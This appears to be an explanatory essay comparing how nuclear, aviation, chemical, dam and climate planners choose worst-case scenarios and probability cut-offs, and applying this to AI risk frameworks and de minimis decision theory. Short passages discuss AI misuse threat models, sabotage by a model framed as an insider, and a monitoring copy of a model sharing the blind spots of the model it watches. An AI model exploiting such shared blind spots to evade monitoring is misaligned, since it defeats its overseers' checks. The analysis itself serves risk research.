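In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. His team combined event trees, which follow what might happen after something goes wrong, with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

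A household water heater shows how a fault tree works. The tank bursts if the relief valve and any one of three temperature controls fail at the same time. If the valve fails one time in 1,000 and each control one time in 100, the chance of a burst is about 3 in 100,000. Engineers can measure how often each part fails and calculate the chance of a burst without ever seeing one.

The AEC expected the study to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and Rasmussen's first rough estimate did. But the draft of August 1974 put the chance at one in 17,000, about 60 times as high. Surprisingly, the main contributors were small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several parts at once, not the large pipe break designers had concentrated on. Designing for the most violent credible accident can therefore miss the most likely route to the same disaster. General Electric,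 whose own probability estimate was the least believable, had made this point about design-basis accidents in the 1960s, and it is one of the better arguments for using probabilities.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version of the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, to fierce criticism. In the summary, the NRC stated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than 100 reactors were. Critics objected to comparing well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with risks as uncertain as those of reactor accidents. The NRC withdrew part of its support for the study in 1979.

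On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misunderstood what was happening during a small leak, and about half the reactor's fuel melted. Regulators had assumed that a plant able to survive a large leak would survive a small one. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission inquiry concluded that some important accidents were outside the design basis or poorly covered by it, and that reviewers had badly neglected human factors.

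The accident restored the study's reputation because it was the kind of accident the study had warned about, but it did not confirm the study's estimate of a one-in-17,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown in the 700 or so reactor-years that NRC staff had counted a year earlier would be only about 4%, so the accident suggests, if anything, that the estimate was too low.

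The NRC then began to regulate some accidents beyond the design basis. It required plants to control the hydrogen that a damaged core produces and to have emergency plans for the surrounding area. In 1986 it adopted a goal that the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident, for an average person living nearby, should be at most 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. Since 1995 its policy has been to use probabilities to complement, not replace, fixed design-basis accidents. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it added protection against extreme events.

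### Aircraft, chemical plants and dams

Aircraft regulators rely more on a numerical threshold. In the United States and Europe, a system failure that would prevent a large passenger aircraft from flying and landing safely must be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance, this means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly for 50,000 hours, a failure at that limit has about a 5% chance of ever happening to any of them.

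Aviation regulators derived the figure much as the AEC did, but they started from accident records. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. The regulators therefore aimed for no more than one accident from system faults per 10 million flight hours on new aircraft. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of that rate. They also kept a fixed rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

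For chemical plants, the US Environmental Protection Agency requires companies to describe a prescribed worst case and a more likely alternative. Take a water treatment works that stores chlorine in one-ton containers, each holding 2,000 pounds. For the worst case, its operator must assume that:

- the largest single container loses everything in ten minutes, or 200 pounds a minute;
- the gas escapes at ground level, on a day as hot as the hottest of the past three years;
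- the wind blows at only 1.5 metres per second and the air is very stable, so the gas disperses slowly;
- walls and other passive barriers may hold some of the gas back, but automatic valves and alarms do not help.

The operator then calculates how far the gas travels before its concentration falls below a set toxic level, and counts the people who live within that distance. For the alternative scenario, the operator can choose a more likely accident, with typical weather and working safety equipment. For example, a leak of 15 pounds a minute that staff stop after 20 minutes would release 300 pounds.

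Neither calculation needs a probability. The plant also does not have to withstand its worst case, because the purpose is to inform regulators and emergency services. A fire brigade can learn something from an extreme scenario even if designing the building to withstand it would be far too expensive.

Dam design comes closest to the original idea of a maximum credible accident. Where a dam's failure would kill many people, engineers have traditionally designed it for the *probable maximum flood*. They estimate the greatest rainfall physically possible over the area, then calculate the flood it would cause under conditions that worsen flooding, such as wet ground. They don't estimate how likely that flood is, despite the word "probable" in its name.

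In 2024 the US National Academies recommended that engineers define extreme rainfall as a depth with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded in a stated climate, instead of as a supposed upper limit. Nobody can demonstrate where such a limit lies, and a warmer atmosphere can hold more water. The new definition better reflects the fact that a larger storm is always possible. However, engineers will have to rely on detailed climate models to use it, because they need the probability of storms far rarer than any in a century or so of rainfall records.

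### What makes a numerical cut-off work

Nobody has tested an aircraft system for a billion hours. Engineers get to one in a billion by multiplying, much as they do for the water heater. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and so does its backup, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion. This works under four conditions:

- Failure records: enough pumps have run for long enough to show how often they fail.
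- Stable designs: next year's pump is like the ones in the records.
- Known physics: engineers can calculate what happens when the pump stops.
- Independent parts: whatever stops one pump does not also stop the other.

The first condition is harder to meet for very safe equipment. NRC staff said in 1978 that highly reliable systems give statisticians more trouble than unreliable ones because they provide so few failures to count.

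Independence is the condition that most often fails unnoticed. If 5% of the pump failures come from something that stops both, such as dirty fuel or a shared power cable, the pair will fail once in 2 million hours, 5,000 times as often as the multiplication gave. At a West German reactor, one manufacturing defect disabled the relays that should have triggered an emergency shutdown. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up.

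People can also be the common cause of several failures. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that risk assessments assume plants always follow the safety rules. A badly run plant may neglect the pump, the backup and the alarm together.

Engineers cannot use past failure rates to calculate the chance of a deliberate attack. An attacker who learns that two pumps share a cable will cut it to disable both. Unlike a storm, an attacker may also change plans in response to the defences.

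Security engineers therefore go back to a fixed worst case, called a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers a facility must be able to defeat. For US nuclear plants, it includes a violent assault by well-trained people who may have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The regulator keeps details such as the number of attackers secret, and gives no probability of an attack. A plant does not have to defend itself against an enemy state. That limit depends partly on what a private company can reasonably do, not only on what is likely.

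### Which conditions hold for AI

AI developers have data on how often some of their safeguards fail. A company can send a filter a million dangerous requests and count how many get through, as OpenAI did on a smaller scale in its test of Astra's refusals. But the count covers only the requests in the test, and a determined attacker will look for requests that work. There is no such count for the catastrophes themselves. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons have historical precedents, but it describes the risks from AI systems acting on their own as "entirely novel".

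The designs also keep changing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after Astra, while an aircraft type may fly for decades. Reactor engineers can start from a list of pipes, but AI developers' frameworks are meant to prepare for future systems more capable than the ones they can test, as the Forum points out. The Forum adds that nuclear power has a clearly defined use and AI does not, so AI developers must anticipate a much wider range of risks.

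Established science helps assess parts of some scenarios. A bomb needs a certain amount of fissile material regardless of a chatbot's advice, and epidemiologists can model how a virus spreads. But nobody can calculate from a model's training what it will do in an unfamiliar situation the way an engineer can calculate the pressure in a pipe.

The assumption that failures are independent is particularly doubtful for AI. Thousands of copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one is likely to defeat the rest. If a developer uses a second copy to monitor the first, both may have the same blind spot, and multiplying their failure rates would be as misleading as it was for the West German relays.

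The Forum says that safety rules in industries such as aviation mostly aim to prevent unintended failures, while AI frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse. This is hard to dispute, even though the Forum has an interest in arguing that numerical limits do not suit its members.

A design basis threat is therefore a closer match for AI misuse than a cut-off of one in a million. OpenAI's "novice" already resembles a design basis threat, since the company asks what this person could do with a model's help, not how many such people will try. For sabotage by the model itself, the closest equivalent is the insider. But the insider a nuclear regulator describes has much the same abilities from year to year, whereas an AI developer would have to revise the description with each new model.

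## How do climate researchers choose their most extreme scenarios?

Climate researchers understand the atmosphere far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. But how hot the planet gets also depends on how much coal, oil and gas people burn this century, which nobody can calculate from physics or past records. So climate researchers, like AI developers, work with scenarios and have to decide how extreme the worst one should be.

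### From a story to a temperature

Every six or seven years, modelling groups around the world run the same set of scenarios. The results feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the latest set, which has seven scenarios. Researchers build each one in three steps. For the most extreme, called High, they are:

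- A storyline about society: nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers, and climate policies collapse.
- An emissions path: a model of energy, land use and the economy turns the storyline into yearly emissions. Carbon dioxide reaches 55 billion tonnes a year in 2100, about a third more than today.
- A climate model run: a second model turns the emissions into temperatures. With a simple climate model, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gets 3.3 °C of warming by 2100 compared with the late 19th century, with a 90% range from 2.6 to 4.4 °C.

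Different storylines can lead to similar emissions. Van Vuuren's team found that a rich, fast-growing world that runs on fossil fuels could emit about as much as the nationalist one. They chose the nationalist storyline because its people would find it harder to adapt. The emissions could still be plausible even if one storyline is far-fetched. Similarly, a novice who could not make a virus the way a developer's AI threat model describes might manage it another way.

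### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They consider a scenario implausible if it is too unlikely to matter for the exercise. They set no numerical threshold for this and admit that the judgement is subjective. The High scenario must be "as high as plausible", so they expect it to be less likely than the middle scenarios.

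Other researchers have estimated probabilities for future emissions, but Van Vuuren's team declined to because the methods require subjective choices that climate researchers disagree about. Emissions in 2080 will depend on elections, wars and inventions, and researchers have no record of these comparable to the failure records used to estimate how often a valve will fail.

Climate researchers also judge the plausibility of emissions paths without including damage from climate change itself, because other researchers will use the results to calculate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. The High scenario therefore assumes that heat and floods do no harm to the world economy during 75 years of burning fuel. It is plausible only on that assumption, which is least realistic for the hottest scenarios.

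When scenarios have no official probabilities, people supply their own. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, complains that consultants and banks have used earlier scenarios as if they were predictions. Counting scenarios doesn't show how likely an outcome is either. If five of ten published scenarios involve a coal boom, that may only be because researchers find coal booms interesting.

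Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) attached probabilities to extreme scenarios in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*. They took 10,000 emissions paths built from experts' forecasts of population, economic growth and emissions, and ran each through about 1,000 versions of a simple climate model. They put the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those of the previous top scenario at 3 in 10,000. That figure is only as reliable as the experts' judgment of very unlikely futures, but it gives critics a specific estimate to dispute.

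### The dispute over RCP8.5

That previous top scenario, SSP5-8.5, succeeded RCP8.5. The 8.5 in both names is the *radiative forcing* in 2100, the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Researchers chose this level in 2007, when it was higher than the forcing in about 90% of published scenarios. Climate modellers needed low, middle and high cases quickly, and the detailed storylines behind them could be written later.

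In the original storyline, the world is crowded and fairly poor, uses energy inefficiently, and burns roughly five times as much coal by 2100. For SSP5-8.5, researchers reached the same forcing with a smaller and much richer population.

Neither was meant as a forecast, but many scientists and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked them to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

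The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), pointing out that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument. That is a good reason to present the argument carefully, but not evidence about how much coal people will burn.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later in 2020. They found that total human carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario's. They also judged RCP8.5 the best match for emissions to mid-century under current and stated policies. Cumulative emissions are the right quantity to check because they largely determine warming. Critics replied that the match depended heavily on estimates of emissions from land use, such as clearing forests.

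Fifteen years is also too short to tell the scenarios apart, because a scenario can match the record closely at first and still be badly wrong about 2100. Suppose one world emits a constant 40 billion tonnes a year, and another starts at 40 billion and increases its emissions by 1% a year. The second world's cumulative emissions are only 7% higher after 15 years, but 48% higher after 75 years.

The IPCC wrote in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021) that the likelihood of high-emissions scenarios such as SSP5-8.5 was "considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector". *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) quotes the rest of the passage, in which the IPCC cites projections that, without new policies, emissions from fossil fuels and industry will stay roughly constant until 2070. Those projections are close to the middle scenarios.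 The IPCC still used SSP5-8.5 throughout the report, partly because the model runs already existed.

### The new upper limit

Van Vuuren's team now calls emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible. They give three reasons: renewable energy has become much cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have not followed the path. Hausfather ran the top scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model:

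| Top scenario | Published | Warming in 2100 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.1 °C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9 °C | 3.7–6.5 °C |
| SSP5-8.5 | late 2010s | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.2 °C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |

Total carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about half as large in High as in SSP5-8.5. High still requires that governments abandon existing climate policies and that the price of renewable energy fall more slowly than it has, perhaps because of shortages of materials. It also uses far more fossil fuel than companies could profitably extract today. Van Vuuren's team argues that this is possible because the amount used is well below estimates of all the fossil fuel in the ground, and new technology or higher prices could make more of it profitable to extract.

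Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, doubts that the new limit is low enough. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, starts from the fact that the world has emitted less and less carbon per unit of energy since around 1900, long before there was any climate policy. A trend that old is strong evidence against a return to coal, though the decline may not continue at the same speed. The dispute about High is partly about what "plausible" means, because both sides agree that the scenario is not likely.

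The researchers also raised the lower limit, screening out hopeful scenarios by the same standard as frightening ones. The set no longer includes a future in which warming never passes 1.5 °C, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as they did in the lowest earlier scenarios. Warming in the new Very Low scenario peaks at about 1.8 °C.

On 16 May 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had just admitted that RCP8.5 was wrong. *Factcheck* (2026), by the climate publication Carbon Brief, replied that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does not develop or own the scenarios and had published no such admission. Researchers can also use a scenario that will never happen. The IPCC wanted to describe a world 4 °C warmer by averaging many models, and according to Schmidt, only the SSP5-8.5 runs reached 4 °C in enough models.

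### Unlikely choices and unlikely physics

Extreme warming could result from an unlikely human choice, such as a fivefold increase in coal use, or from an unlikely natural response, in which the climate warms unusually fast from ordinary emissions. Cheap solar panels are evidence against the increase in coal use but have no bearing on how strongly the climate responds to emissions, so a researcher who drops the highest emissions path has not ruled out extreme warming.

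Hausfather's figures show how much warming depends on the climate's response to emissions. The Medium scenario, in which countries keep their 2025 policies and add no new ones, leads to 2.9 °C of warming by 2100, but the top of its 90% range is 3.9 °C. A world with medium emissions and a sensitive climate could end up hotter than one with High emissions and an average climate. Medium has about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100, and about a 25% chance by 2150. The World Climate Research Programme, which organises the model comparisons, also warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

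Sarofim and colleagues estimated a 0.03% chance of exceeding the old top scenario's emissions in 2100, but a roughly 0.5% chance of exceeding its forcing of 8.5 watts. The second chance is about 18 times as high, mainly because warming may weaken the natural processes that remove carbon dioxide and methane from the air. The chance of exceeding 8.5 watts rises to about 7% by 2150. The researchers treat a high-end scenario as relevant to policy if its probability is at least 1%, so 8.5 watts meets their threshold for 2150 but not for 2100.

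Earlier rounds of modelling left out some of this uncertainty because every group had to use the same carbon dioxide concentrations. In the new round, most models will start from emissions and calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air.

Schmidt gives another reason to keep very high scenarios. When researchers ran models of the Greenland ice sheet, no model showed the ice melting as fast as it really was, even with RCP8.5's forcing. If a model reacts too weakly, an exaggerated input may give a more realistic answer. This is a risky way to correct a model, since two errors that cancel out in Greenland may not do so in Antarctica. But the Greenland result shows that the hottest model run is not an upper limit on what could happen.

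Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objects to arguments like these. He accuses Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using the new scenarios to "smuggle" RCP8.5 back into the debate. That would be a fair criticism of someone who presented a very hot future as the expected result of today's policies, but not of someone who gives the 3% or 25% figure and explains that it comes from uncertainty about the climate.

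### Planning without a probability

Nobody has a trustworthy probability for the collapse of an ice sheet. Researchers have found ways to make such events useful to planners anyway.

The IPCC uses the term *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes* for events whose probability is low or poorly known but whose effects could be severe. Examples are an ice-sheet collapse, an abrupt change in ocean currents, and warming well above the range the IPCC considers very likely. In 2021 it projected that under SSP5-8.5 the sea would probably be 0.63 to 1.01 metres higher in 2100 than around the year 2000. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up. AI developers apply safeguards when they cannot rule out a risk, but the IPCC only reports the possibility and leaves each government to decide what to do about it.

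A *physical storyline* describes one event in detail. It differs from the storylines about society that lie behind emissions paths. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues, who set out the method in 2018, define it as a physically self-consistent unfolding of past events, or of plausible future ones. They ask what would drive the event and whether those causes are plausible, rather than estimate how likely it is.

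Suppose a storm once dropped 100 millimetres of rain on a city in a day, and the drains could barely carry it away. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the same storm in a world 2 °C warmer might drop about 114 millimetres. The city's engineers can work out which streets would flood without knowing how often such storms will come, but they need that frequency to decide how much to spend on bigger drains. A vivid story like this may also make people think the event is more likely than it is.

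Researchers make *high-end sea-level estimates* by adding up the largest contributions from ice sheets, glaciers and warming seawater that they consider physically plausible. Roderik van de Wal and colleagues published a set of these estimates for coastal planners in 2022. They estimated that sea level would rise by up to 0.9 metres by 2100 and 2.5 metres by 2300 with 2 °C of warming, and by up to 1.6 and 10.4 metres with about 5 °C.

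Take a harbour town where the worst storm it plans for would bring the water 3 metres above the average sea level of 2000. If the local sea rises as much as the global average, the town has these options for 2100:

| What the town plans for | Rise | Height of wall |
|---|---|---|
| top of the IPCC's likely range with middling emissions | 0.76 m | about 3.8 m |
| high-end estimate, 2 °C | 0.9 m | 3.9 m |
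| high-end estimate, about 5 °C | 1.6 m | 4.6 m |
| the rise the IPCC could not rule out | almost 2 m | almost 5 m |

The town could avoid committing to one row now by building a 3.9-metre wall on foundations strong enough for 4.6 metres, then deciding whether to raise it once the sea has risen by, say, 0.4 metres. The extreme estimate would then determine the width of the foundations, which would be expensive to change later, but not yet the height of the wall. A nuclear power station on the same coast might build to the highest figure at once.

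Emissions still affect which scenarios researchers choose. In Hausfather's runs, the High scenario has less than a 5% chance of reaching 5 °C by 2100, so the 1.6-metre estimate now looks less likely than it did in 2022. But it was included partly because ice sheets might respond more strongly than models suggest, and cheap solar power has not made that less likely.

The method works because the sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it. An AI developer that wanted to delay an expensive safeguard in the same way would need a warning sign that reliably appears long before the harm does.

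### A public test of plausibility

Since 2021, researchers at the University of Hamburg have published the *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook*, which tries to judge openly which climate futures are plausible. They choose a future, such as one in which the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050, and examine ten social forces that could bring it about, including UN negotiations, national laws, protests, lawsuits, companies' behaviour and what people consume. For each force, they ask which conditions help or hinder it and whether it is now pushing hard enough toward that future.

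The first edition concluded that it was not plausible for the world to eliminate its net emissions by 2050. Based on this and evidence about how sensitive the climate is, it judged warming below about 1.7 °C or above about 4.9 °C by 2100 implausible. The 2023 edition also covered six physical processes, such as thawing permafrost and the loss of polar ice. It found that limiting warming to 1.5 °C was not plausible, mainly because society was changing too slowly. Most social forces supported lower emissions, but not fast enough, and companies and consumers were holding progress back.

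These are still expert judgements, and another group might weigh lawsuits against consumption differently. But a reader who disagrees can see which of the ten judgements to dispute. Outsiders can't do this with Google's "main foreseeable paths". An AI version of the Hamburg method might list the conditions for a novice to make a virus, such as access to materials, laboratory skill and a chatbot's help, and publish a judgement on each. Some details would have to stay secret, which is less of a problem for climate policy.

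### Is there too little research on catastrophe?

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including societal collapse and human extinction. They defined extreme climate change as 3 °C or more by 2100. They wanted more research on how warming could cause mass deaths, for example through famine, war and disease, and on how one crisis could set off another. They also proposed a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

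Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already relied too heavily on extreme scenarios, because so many studies used RCP8.5. They warned against overstating catastrophic risks as well as understating them. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

Both sides have a point, because they are counting different things. Thousands of studies can use RCP8.5 to estimate, say, how much less wheat a region would grow, without anyone examining whether several failed harvests at once could bring down a government. Dropping RCP8.5 would answer the critics' main complaint but would not fill the gap that Kemp's team described. That gap would remain just as important, because Hausfather's estimate of warming in the Medium scenario, 2.9 °C, is almost at the team's threshold for extreme climate change.

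The exchange did not settle how likely such a collapse is. Kemp and colleagues made a good case for more research, but research is cheap compared with cutting emissions or moving cities. A scenario can be worth researching on much weaker evidence than an expensive safeguard would require. OpenAI's Research Categories are based on a similar distinction.

### Scenarios that prevent themselves

If a frightening scenario leads people to act, it becomes less likely, so it may never happen even if it was plausible at first. Some of the policies that made RCP8.5 implausible exist because governments took warnings of severe warming seriously.

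But people who issued a warning can also claim too much credit when the outcome is avoided. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7 °C more warming by 2100 than today's policies do. Hausfather estimates that only about 0.7 °C of that difference comes from progress in cutting emissions. The rest is there because the scenario was never very likely. The estimate is rough, but it is the right kind of calculation because it separates the warming people prevented from warming that would not have happened even without those cuts.

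The calculation is harder for AI. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain AI catastrophe had a 20% chance or a 1% chance of happening without safeguards. Developers add safeguards that make it ten times less likely in either case, and it doesn't happen. The chances with safeguards were 2% and 0.1%, so the absence of a catastrophe should lower this person's confidence in the 20% estimate only from 50% to 49.5%. Without safeguards, the same outcome would have lowered it to about 45%.

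Climate researchers can avoid this problem by tracking the steps that lead to the harm. Every year they can measure coal use, the price of solar panels and the temperature, and compare each with what the scenario assumed. An AI developer could similarly count how many people try to get help with a pathogen, and record how far they get before a filter stops them. These counts would miss anyone who was never caught or who gave up before trying, but they would be more informative than the absence of an epidemic.

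Scenario designers can also include people's reaction to climate damage in a scenario. In the new set, High-to-Low follows much the same path as High until mid-century, when people respond to the damage they see. They cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2100, and warming reaches 2.8 °C instead of 3.3 °C. Having both scenarios lets researchers study the danger and the response separately, so they don't need to leave out High in the hope that people will react in time.

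Calling an outcome implausible can also affect whether it happens. If governments stop trying to limit warming to 1.5 °C because the Hamburg researchers concluded that meeting the limit was implausible, warming will be more likely to exceed it.

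## How small must a probability be before it can be ignored?

Sarofim's team treated an extreme climate scenario as relevant to policy if its probability was at least 1%. American nuclear regulators worry about some accidents that are expected to happen only once in 10 million years. Both cut-offs can be sensible, because the probability at which a danger deserves attention depends on how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent.

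### The break-even rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L. On average it pays for itself if the probability of the loss is higher than C/(rL).

Suppose a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions costs a developer $20 million a year, including the cost of annoying customers, and prevents 40% of the outbreaks people would otherwise cause with the chatbot's help. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the filter breaks even when the yearly probability of such an outbreak without it is $20 million divided by $400 billion (40% of $1 trillion), or one in 20,000.

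The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. If this developer's chatbot accounted for 5% of that risk, the probability would be about one in 6,700, three times the break-even figure. But a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less. With the same 5% share, the probability would be at most one in 400,000, and the filter would cost at least 20 times as much as it saved.

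Suppose the filter guards against a scenario in which everyone dies. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion and the break-even probability falls to about one in 1.6 billion. It falls much further if the loss includes everyone who would have been born later. If L is large enough, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any precaution. No developer could afford all of these precautions, and some would conflict. For example, a developer can't both publish a model's weaknesses to help defenders prevent a catastrophe and keep them secret from attackers who might cause one.

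### Treating small risks as zero

One approach is to set a *de minimis threshold*, a probability below which a risk counts as zero however bad the outcome. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends this approach, as the philosopher Nicholas Smith did in 2014. A planner ignores every outcome with a probability below the threshold, adjusts the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and then weighs costs and benefits as usual.

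One argument for a threshold is that people who always maximize expected value can end up ruined. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* retells a story in which the devil visits someone with a year to live. He offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. Then he offers ten times as many years for a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each trade increases the expected number of happy years, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21.

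However, anyone who wants to stop trading has to explain why a particular trade is bad when it offers ten times as much life for a 0.1% lower chance. Kosonen finds strong arguments on both sides and regards the debate as unresolved. Another option is to cap how good or bad any outcome can be, which stops L from growing forever. But if the cap is very high, tiny probabilities may still determine the decision.

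Under a probability threshold like the nuclear regulators' cut-offs, whether a risk can be ignored depends on how the planner divides it up. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines someone who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 nearby houses has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. With a threshold of one in 15,000, the homeowner must consider "asbestos" but can ignore "blue asbestos" and "brown asbestos", at one in 20,000 each, even though the dust is equally harmful either way. Always using the finest division doesn't help, because with enough detail every possible outcome falls below the threshold and can be ignored.

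Adding up risks across people causes a similar problem. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold fails whether planners apply it locally or to everyone at once. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 100 million people a one-in-2-million chance of death. If every town ignores risks below one in a million, none will act on the chemical, though it will probably kill about 50 people. A national regulator could add up the risk across towns, but would also have to add the risks from other chemicals, now and in the future. Nobody can do this completely, and a threshold that requires it no longer saves any work.

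AI developers face the same problem. If each of 200 model releases had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer that ignored probabilities below one in 10,000 would ignore every release's risk, even though the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about one in 500.

Aven and Seif replied that the de minimis principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). That seems right about daily life, since nobody could function while weighing every remote danger. It is less convincing for a company that makes one decision affecting millions of people and can pay someone to add up the risks.

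Martin Smith would still ignore some risks, but without using a probability threshold. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, despite a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. They would not enter a stranger in a lottery that kills the holder of one marked ticket, however many tickets there were. Smith thinks these cases differ because a death on the drive would require something abnormal, such as failed brakes, while drawing the marked ticket would be as normal as drawing any other. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject this version too, and Smith has defended it since. Smith's version would also be hard to apply to a new AI model, because nobody yet knows what is normal for one.

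### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked how to respond to a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out if refused. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number of threatened deaths can grow much faster than the probability of the threat being real shrinks, so a person who decides by multiplying the two will pay.

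In Bostrom's (2009) version, *Pascal's mugging*, the victim values his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives the victim an expected 100 happy days, and the victim hands over the wallet.

With a de minimis threshold, the victim can refuse. He could also reply that he believes the mugger less as the promise grows. If doubling the promise at least halves its probability, a bigger promise never makes the offer much better. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty of this kind. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss claims about huge stakes that were probable enough to take seriously.

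Hiller and Hasan give a better reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). The victim has no more reason to expect a fantastic reward for handing over the wallet than for keeping it, since some other magical being might reward people who refuse. The mugger has only drawn attention to one of many equally unlikely possibilities, which cancel out.

This reply also helps separate serious scenarios from silly ones. It works against the mugger, because nothing connects handing over the wallet to the reward, but not against the scenario of a novice with a chatbot. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus makes an outbreak more likely, and there is no equally good reason to think it makes one less likely by the same amount. OpenAI's requirement of a causal pathway is therefore useful even though it excludes few scenarios, because it removes those that give no reason to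 think AI would make the catastrophe more likely rather than less.

People who worry about AI are sometimes accused of falling for Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* replies that the probabilities they give are far from tiny. That is a good answer to the accusation, though it doesn't show that their probabilities are right.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell which risks are below it. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

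P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first half of the formula covers the case in which the report is right, and the second half covers the case in which it contains a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being seriously mistaken and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The second half then comes to one in a million. The total risk is about 1,000 times what the report estimated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

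One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

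The correction matters only for very small estimates. If the estimated risk is 10%, adding one in a million to allow for possible error makes no practical difference.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. A flawed argument doesn't by itself imply danger. For example, dropping a pencil is safe even if someone's proof that it is safe contains a mistake. Critics of a safety argument therefore need some reason to think the danger would be real if the argument were wrong. Critics of particle colliders had only a speculative reason.

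### The collider reviews

In 1999 physicists were preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider, RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

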